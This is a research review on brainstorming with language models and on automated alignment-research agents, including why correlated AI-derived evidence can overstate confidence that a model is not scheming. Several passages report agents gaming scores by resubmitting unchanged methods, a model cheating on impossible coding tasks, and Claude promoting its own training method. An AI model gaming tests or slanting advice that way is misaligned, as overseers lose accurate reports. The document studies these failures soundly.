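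| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another random result |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
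| Factual explanation | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as the plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Another point of view |

Most brainstorming involves open problems, where a new approach counts as a real difference but renaming the same approach doesn't. Embeddings can miss this distinction. In a small study, 11 people judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Their judgements correlated with embedding distance at 0.78 overall, but only 0.66 for open problems and designs. Models given the kind of difference to look for matched people's judgements better, with overall correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

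Even in creative writing, less variety can come with better answers. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after the usual training. But a model acting as judge chose the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The trained model is the better choice for a parent who needs one bedtime story, but the lost variety matters more to an editor putting together a collection.

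Asking for variety can also lead to wrong answers. Jain and colleagues asked models for five answers to questions with only one correct answer. General instructions to give different answers produced about two different ones on average, so at least one had to be wrong. When the instructions matched the type of question, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one answer. For maths problems, matched instructions led the models to give two or three different methods, which a general request for variety had not done.

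## What happens when models propose research directions?

Several teams have asked models for research ideas and then checked whether the ideas were new and worked. Because the models mostly worked alone, these studies show what ideas a researcher might get from a model, but not what the researcher would do with them.

### New to reviewers, but often repeated

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's ideas with those of experts. The study paid 49 researchers who work on language technology to write one project proposal each about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a model. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source.

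Reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. Feasibility ratings did not reliably differ. The experts may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea only after joining the study. On average, the experts ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

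The program first generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Its prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked for something different, but only 200 ideas remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The longer the program ran, the fewer new ideas it added.

The true number of distinct ideas may be higher than 200. An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, and Schaeffer and colleagues later found that many pairs of different metaphors pass that threshold. Late in a run, each new idea could also match any of thousands of earlier ones by accident. But Si and colleagues chose the threshold after reading pairs of ideas themselves, which makes large errors less likely.

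Even with 200 distinct ideas, researchers who use the same model would soon overlap. If 20 researchers each took one idea at random from 200 equally common ones, there would be a 63% chance that at least two of them got the same idea. The chance would be higher if the model suggested some ideas more often than others. Reviewers could still consider each researcher's proposal novel.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

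The same team then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

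| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 19 expert ideas and 24 from the model, that final difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared, but weaker evidence that its ideas were worse.

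In most cases, scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For the excitement of the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. A researcher who picks the most exciting proposal from a model's list therefore has little reason to expect it to produce the most exciting results.

Participants could change details such as the datasets, but not the core method. This made the experiment a fair test of the original proposals, but few people would choose to work that way. Someone developing the same idea with a chatbot could replace the weak part after the first failed test, which would make some of the idea their own.

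### Ideas from other people's papers

The reviewers in the first study judged whether ideas seemed new, but nobody asked them to look for copying. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that a model's proposal was copied and to search for the source. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program, and 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what models could do.

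In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if much of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) had a score of 4 or 5 that the authors confirmed. The share is 36% if cases in which no author could be reached are included.

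One of Si and colleagues' published examples was a proposal to use a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. The experts traced it to a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, which used the ordinary mathematical term "weighted adjacency matrix" instead. The other steps also matched, and Lin and colleagues confirmed the match.

An idea's origin can therefore predate the conversation with the model. A complete chat log would show that the model proposed the resonance graph, but a researcher who credited the model on that basis would still leave out the people who published the method first.

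Such sources are hard to find automatically. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o paraphrase published papers, then tested whether software could identify the originals. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the 36 originals they were tested on. Language models recognised about 89% of the matches when given both texts, so the main difficulty is finding the right paper to compare. Asking a model for references didn't solve the problem either, because in a few informal tests the models mostly cited well-known papers.

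The 24% is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since nobody searched equally hard for the sources of proposals written by people. Experts who expect copying may also see it too readily. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. Similarity also can't establish whether a model reproduced a paper from its training data or combined common techniques in the same way, although Gupta and Pruthi call the documents "skillfully plagiarized". The earlier paper deserves a citation in either case.

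### Better experiments, but few new parts

These results mostly come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models are much better at planning experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and no other AI help.

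Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

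The models achieved this almost entirely with published techniques. Another model, which could search the web, sorted 540 of their final submissions into four groups:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
- **Modified:** at least one published part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

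None of the models' submissions counted as invented. Missed sources are unlikely to explain this, because failing to find a source would make a submission look more original than it was. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that people are more inventive than models on these tasks, which may not require invention. It also gave everyone the problem to solve, so it can't show whether models are good at choosing problems.

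### Nine agents with one problem

Researchers who take directions from the same model may all end up working on the same thing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this with teams of AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They call the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) because each one proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments by itself.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

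PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75.

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6. In one team, every agent started with a different direction. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes these directions as deliberately vague, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or giving some training examples more weight. The other team's agents had no separate directions. Agents could read their teammates' results and code on a shared forum.

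To track how varied the work was, Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Wen and colleagues then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families a team's agents were using at each point. The effective number of ideas is based on the same measure, but here the entropy is given in bits, using logarithms to base 2. Nine agents working on nine different families would have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six worked on self-training and three on combining several models, the entropy would be 0.9 bits, about the same as for two equally common families.

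The agents without separate directions quickly settled on a few families of methods, including self-training. According to Anthropic, they reached a PGR "almost triple the human baseline" of 0.23, or a little under 0.69. The agents with separate directions continued to try varied approaches and reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days.

That baseline is weak evidence of how good people's ideas are. Two of the researchers set it by tuning four published methods over seven days, while the directed agents could try anything and worked for a total of 800 hours. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, which probably inflated it. When Wen and colleagues applied the best method to new tasks, it scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. Another successful method did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4 when they tried it with Anthropic's production training system.

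The agents could have converged for two reasons. They all ran on the same model, so they may have started with the same idea, as Anderson and colleagues think ChatGPT users did. They could also read each other's results, so one good early score may have led the rest to try the same approach. Running a team without the forum would help distinguish these explanations.

The difference between the teams was large, but there was only one team of each kind. Because teammates influenced each other, the comparison has closer to one independent observation per condition than nine. A second pair of teams might have produced a much smaller gap.

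More specific starting points didn't work as well. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large set of detailed ideas for the agents to test, and the agents made much less progress. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. A vague direction let the agents change their plans after a bad result. It also meant that the agents supplied nearly all the detail of the method, even when a person had chosen the direction. Some of these methods succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

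### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem, after four other agents surveyed the literature for them. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score.

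The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closes. It combines several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scores zero. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most of those for a given problem were of the same type. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues call each problem a "method monoculture" and attribute the pattern to the dominant literature. That is plausible, because the most common method differed between problems, which a general preference in the model wouldn't explain.

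These types are broad, so two methods that both use preference optimization can have quite different training data. On two of the problems, the agents started by training models on example answers, then switched to preference optimization about halfway through, when it scored better.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. Variety stayed about the same or fell slightly during a run, while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence that variety doesn't help. On average, runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, before many settled on a single mechanism, but this doesn't show that variety helps, because the first improvements are usually the easiest in any search. To test whether variety helps, researchers would have to change how varied the search is and compare the results.

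### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

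The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas or improve them after seeing a score. The agents also had many more attempts, with about 150 scored methods per problem against an average of four human ideas. If both sets of scores followed the same bell curve, the best of four attempts would be about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents would then win easily even though their typical idea was no better.

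It's also uncertain whether all 30 ideas came from people. Participants could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposal, but the rules said that "the concept must be the researcher's own". Participants confirmed that they understood the rules, software checked the proposals for originality, and another expert reviewed them. These checks couldn't rule out that a participant got the concept from a chatbot, so the study relied on participants' word for that.

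A researcher could break this rule unknowingly by forgetting that an idea came from a chatbot. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often made this mistake a week after writing up a chatbot's idea themselves. The error may have been rarer in Chen's study, where participants had much less time to forget, but confirming that would require a log of each researcher's conversations.

Comparing proposals isn't enough to establish where an idea came from. For reducing deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in the details. The researcher may have got the idea from a model, but both proposals cite the same earlier work on this kind of training, so the researcher and the agent could easily have reached it separately.

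### Why different starting points helped only once

In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs one human idea each as a starting point. The agents had to implement that idea first, but could then change it or abandon it for something better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The two experiments tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Wen and colleagues that directions helped a lot. Wen and colleagues tested whether spreading out helps by comparing nine different directions with none, while Chen and colleagues tested who should choose the starting point by comparing a person's choice with the agents' own. Agents in both of Chen's groups had also read a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

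Another of Chen's experiments is closer to Wen's. In it, 21 teams worked on the problem of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea for all five agents, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The three kinds of team performed about equally well.

The different ideas made the search more varied at first. Entropy started at 1.9 bits (equivalent to roughly four equally common families), compared with 1.5 bits (roughly three) for teams that shared one idea. The difference was gone after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits, little more than one family. Wen's directed agents, however, kept working on different things. Different starting points may help only if agents don't all move to the same method soon afterwards.

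It isn't clear why Chen's agents converged faster. They began every attempt in a fresh session by reading a leaderboard of all the team's methods, which may have drawn them to whichever was ahead. Wen's agents could also read each other's results, but had no fixed routine. The problems may also differ in how good the obvious method is. If the agents' favourite approach to jailbreaks was already close to the best available, trying others would have gained them little. On weak-to-strong supervision, the favourites were clearly worse than what the other team found.

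Chance is another possibility, since Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of each kind and Wen and colleagues only one. A better test would give many teams different vague directions and, in half of them, stop the agents from switching for the first 50 methods.

### Filtering for novelty

Another way to broaden the search is to reject ordinary ideas. Chen and colleagues repeated the search this way for sycophancy and power seeking. An agent could test a method only if Claude Sonnet 5, after searching the web, rated it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it would be to a researcher who knows the literature. Agents could submit as many proposals as they liked. The table shows AI judges' novelty ratings for the resulting methods, on a scale from 1 to 100.

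| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |

Without the filter, the agents' best methods were about as novel as the human ideas. Novelty rose with the filter partly because it let through only methods that a similar judge had already rated above 60. Still, the results show that the agents could come up with less obvious methods that worked. With the filter, the best score was higher on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking.

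Chen and colleagues also tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. The novel method against power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. The novel method against sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, even though it had scored higher on the benchmarks. Two problems are too few to say whether novelty usually helps.

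### Choosing a direction without a score

The agents in both studies could test an idea and drop it if it scored badly. Many alignment questions have no such score, so someone has to judge from a proposal whether a direction is worth months of work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make this judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored clearly higher. They estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and most models were hard to distinguish from guessing.

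Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Someone choosing from a chatbot's list of suggestions is also comparing answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing such proposals pay too much attention to how well each one answers the question.

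However, a model can agree with experts and still be wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of a proposal poorly predicted how the finished project would turn out. Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so when a model disagreed with the researchers, we don't know which picked the better project.

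## When does it matter where a research idea came from?

Someone choosing between two untested research proposals may want to know whether a chatbot suggested one of them. The obvious objection is that a proposal's origin doesn't affect whether it would work. A training method that makes a model more honest does so whether a professor, a student or a chatbot thought of it first.

### Judging an idea by its origin

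The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose the election otherwise. Voters may think less of her for it, but her position could still be right.

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the "context of discovery", which covers how a scientist arrived at an idea, and the "context of justification", which covers the reasons for accepting it. In a passage that *The Fall of Reichenbach* quotes, he leaves discovery to psychology and wants the logic of science to deal only with justification. On this view, experiments on memory and brainstorming can explain how people get their ideas but can't show whether the ideas are good.

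Philosophers still argue about what the distinction is for. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, builds on Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the distinction mainly separates describing what scientists do from judging it. On this reading, an idea's history can count as long as someone can explain why it bears on the idea's merits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, puts the objection in terms of probability in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If H is a claim, A the argument for it and S the person making the argument, then for a reader who fully understands the argument

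P(H | A, S) = P(H | A)

Once a reader has checked every step of a proof, knowing who wrote it doesn't affect whether they should believe it. The source matters to the extent that the reader can't check the argument, and few proposals for a year of research come with anything close to a proof.

It's also hard to find an idea with a single origin. Researchers take methods from papers, questions from supervisors and objections from reviewers, and this doesn't count against their work. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person's thinking can extend beyond the brain. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. If they are right, a chatbot that a researcher consults all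 day might be part of her mind, and asking which of them had an idea would make little sense.

The comparison is imperfect, because Otto wrote down the address himself after learning it, while a chatbot can supply things the researcher has never considered. But if we accept it and count the model as part of her mind, the model is also part of the minds of thousands of other researchers who use it, which matters when they compare their conclusions.

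### Trusting a hunch

Klement thinks the objection is right in many cases but not all. If someone with good eyesight saw a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away, how they formed the belief is a good reason to think it is true. Arguments that a belief is false because of how it was formed are usually much weaker. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it but doesn't show that it is false.

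Likewise, finding out that a chatbot suggested a research direction removes whatever support the researcher had drawn from thinking the idea came from somewhere else, but it is not evidence against the direction.

People do treat an idea's origin as evidence for it, often without noticing. Klement imagines feeling sure that the 2004 Summer Olympics will be in Athens but not remembering how he learned it. He can still treat the feeling as evidence if the best explanation for it is that he picked up the fact from a reliable source. Researchers can reason about their hunches in the same way. Someone who has trained models for five years and suspects that a method will fail has good reason to take the suspicion seriously, because it probably comes from that experience. If it came from a chatbot's remark last month, the experience does little to support it.

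In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, participants who had written up a chatbot's idea themselves usually claimed the idea as their own a week later. A researcher who makes this mistake may trust the chatbot's suggestion as if it came from their own experience. The suggestion could be excellent, but the researcher would be wrong about why they believe in it.

### When agreement is the evidence

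An idea's origin matters more when people judge the idea by how many others agree with it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two disagreeing experts but can't follow their technical arguments. The novice could check how many other experts agree with each. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The novice learns no more from hearing a hundred of these followers than from hearing the guru.

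Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. The new odds that a direction is good are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the direction is good than if it is bad. Suppose one in ten directions of a certain kind is good, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and a researcher is three times as likely to endorse a good direction as a bad one. Suppose also that three researchers endorse the same direction.

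If the three people judged the direction independently, the odds that it is good become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 9, or 27 to 9, which is a 75% chance. If all three are passing on one model's suggestion, and the model is as good a judge as any of them, there is only one judgement to count, so the odds are 3 to 9, a 25% chance. A colleague who hears the three endorsements would notice no difference between the two cases.

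Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a researcher judging alone endorses 60% of good directions and 20% of bad ones, which gives the same ratio of three. The first endorsement repeats the model's suggestion. The other two researchers have also seen the suggestion, and if they go along with it half the time without judging for themselves, each would endorse a good direction 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and a bad one 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each of their endorsements then multiplies the odds that the direction is good by only 1.33.

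| How often the other two just go along | Each multiplies the odds by | Chance that the direction is good |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.00 | 75% |
| A quarter of the time | 1.75 | 51% |
| Half the time | 1.33 | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 1.13 | 30% |
| Always | 1.00 | 25% |

With these invented numbers, going along only a quarter of the time removes about half of what the two extra endorsements would have added. This is because a researcher who judges alone rarely endorses a bad direction, so even occasional copying adds a lot of false endorsements.

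In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind Goldman's example, that opinions which aren't independent add nothing. Dependent opinions can carry information. If people follow a guru because he has often been right, a stranger can learn something about him from the number of followers. Researchers learn less from how many people follow a chatbot, since most already know the main models and have their own view of how reliable they are.

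A more useful question is what evidence each person had. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that someone who defers to two experts should try to account for the evidence behind each opinion, and that the result therefore depends on how the experts' evidence is related. Suppose you are 50% confident in a claim and two experts each tell you they are 75% confident. If both read the same study, you should end up at 75%. If they read independent studies, each study triples your odds, so you should end up at 9 to 1, or 90%.

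Three researchers can get an idea from the same chatbot and still provide three separate pieces of evidence if each tests it on different models with different data, as in the top row of the table. Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification holds in this case, because a shared discovery does no harm when the justifications are separate. The shared source becomes a problem when people treat several researchers having the same idea as a reason to believe it.

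Careful judgements may not be independent either. If all three researchers read the model's case for the direction, and that case left out the main objection, they may each think hard about it and still miss the objection.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Alignment researchers have already worried about this problem in work done entirely by AI agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan to hand over alignment research in stages, with each generation of agents helping to show that the next one is safe. The plan depends on what they call an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

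Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, while a fuzzy task does not. People may still be good at judging the result of a fuzzy task, as when they say whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. They think alignment has many of these, because nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to test weaker models or artificial situations, then judge how far the results apply to the AI they are worried about.

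Where ideas came from also matters when combining results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. If treated as independent, the papers make scheming look unlikely, but they might all assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how far off the assessment could be. Suppose the AI is as likely to be scheming as not before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming AI would produce these results just as often as a safe one. If we set the probability of the ten results at 1 for a safe AI, it is 0.1 + 0.9/1,024 for a scheming one, or about 0.101. The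 chance of scheming is then

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

That is about 90 times higher than the first estimate, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such overlaps. Agents can share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases. Research projects share assumptions and techniques, whoever carries them out. Some overlaps are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same tool, but others are hard to find even by comparing every pair of papers. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help you guess another, but knowing any two lets you work out the third.

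Human science has the same weaknesses but has usually recovered from its mistakes. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They changed their minds only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing often corrects such mistakes, but argue that alignment researchers can't count on this. If researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, a company may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

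The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. It cites evidence that current models make errors, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but this doesn't show that errors in their research papers are correlated. The best evidence for correlated outputs is indirect. Models often give similar answers to open questions, and agents working on alignment problems tend to settle on the same few methods.

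In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add steering a body of research to the list of tasks. This means deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Researchers make this kind of decision when choosing what to work on next, and many can now talk it over with a chatbot.

### When people publish the model's ideas

Bowkis and colleagues write about agents that produce the research themselves. Applying their argument to people who brainstorm with models is an inference, but the problem could be harder to see there. Someone who reads ten papers by copies of one agent knows that the same model wrote them and can look for a shared flaw. If ten people develop a model's suggestion and publish under their own names, the papers seem independent.

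Asking the researchers may not help, since they could sincerely say the idea was theirs. Suppose three groups propose the same way of detecting deception to a funder, and each says, when asked, that it thought of the idea itself. In the worked example, the funder would estimate a 75% chance that the direction is good, when the correct estimate is 25%. The funder might also take the three proposals as signs of an active field, when a broader set of projects would have covered more ground.

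The mistake would be worse if models favoured certain directions for reasons unrelated to the quality of those directions, perhaps because training had made them more salient. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, a 2024 forum post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes long conversations with early versions of Claude. Whatever alignment problem he raised, Claude tried to present Constitutional AI as the solution. Anthropic had trained Claude with this method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

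Demski thinks Anthropic only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself, and that the enthusiasm was a side effect. Claude also tended to defend the kind of experimental safety work done at Anthropic against more theoretical approaches. If other researchers had similar conversations, some may have come away more interested in Constitutional AI for what seemed to them like their own reasons.

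Demski's account is one user's impression of models that are now several generations old, and he says he has no systematic experiments. Newer models may not have this habit. An alignment researcher could also easily notice Claude promoting the method Anthropic used to train it. A preference for a less recognisable method that was merely more common in the model's training data would be harder to detect.

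No published studies or surveys appear to cover how often alignment researchers take research directions from models, or how well they remember doing so. The closest surveys cover other groups. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) asked published researchers from many fields how they use language models, and listed "ideation and framing" as one of six kinds of use. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, more than 80% of whom had tried chatbots in their research. Those uses could range from fixing grammar to choosing a topic.

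The case for concern about alignment researchers therefore rests on separate findings: models give similar suggestions, people who work with those suggestions often forget where they came from, and groups that use AI end up with slightly more similar ideas. Nobody has traced one suggestion from a model through several researchers to a field's opinion of it. The people in the experiments had little at stake and mostly weren't experts, while alignment researchers may know these problems well and discount what a chatbot tells them. The effect could be large, or too small to matter compared with everything else that shapes a research field.

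### Where a test can decide

Where an idea came from doesn't matter much if a good test is available. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle much, so people have to rely on thinking it through. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, but he thinks people have a much weaker record with conceptual research.

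A chatbot's role in an idea should matter least in the first group and most in the third. Chen and colleagues' study, in which agents looked for ways to reduce deception and other failures, belongs in the first. The agents' methods clustered around the dominant literature, but each method got its own score, so nobody had to treat popularity as evidence. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on why the results may not carry over to fuzzier work.

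Even with a benchmark, it can matter how someone got a score. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have thought the method was better than it was.

Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the agents' success depended partly on choosing several benchmarks well. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually, and warn that a hidden flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it. If several teams took a measure from the same model, their high scores could all be wrong in the same way.

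Some of the overlap between researchers would exist without any AI. Alignment is a small and young field, and people who read the same papers and forum posts will often reach the same conclusions. To judge how much overlap AI adds, we would need to know how much there would be without it, and nobody has measured that. A model might even reduce the overlap for someone who would otherwise ask only the people in their own office, though those people may be using the same model.

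Refusing to use models' ideas would also carry a risk. Carlsmith fears that AI will speed up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", who may run out of time. There is evidence that models can already contribute. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

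Forum writers disagree about how much of safety research could be automated. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research isn't drastically different from other research, which would mean methods for automating science should help with it too. But the post also gives two reasons for doubt, that safety research is harder to verify and that it may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs.

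Demski's experience fits those doubts. He found Claude useful for programming, because he could keep pointing out faults until the code worked, but got "garbage" when he discussed the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. He still wanted developers to make models better at safety research, so that models wouldn't speed up only capabilities work.

The probability argument doesn't support refusing to brainstorm with AI either. In the worked example, the model's single suggestion raised the chance that the direction was good from 10% to 25%, which could easily justify a week of experiments. The error came from counting that suggestion three times. A researcher who avoids chatbots could still make this error, because colleagues who recommend a direction may have got it from a chatbot.

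## Which practices keep track of ideas and keep them varied?

Most advice on brainstorming with AI aims to help people keep track of whose idea was whose or avoid ending up with the same ideas as everyone else. Little of it has been tested directly. No experiment seems to have checked whether keeping a record helps people remember, a week later, which ideas were theirs. There is some evidence that people who think alone before they ask a chatbot end up with ideas less like the chatbot's. Most other tests of ways to keep ideas varied have looked at what models write, which may differ from what people come up with.

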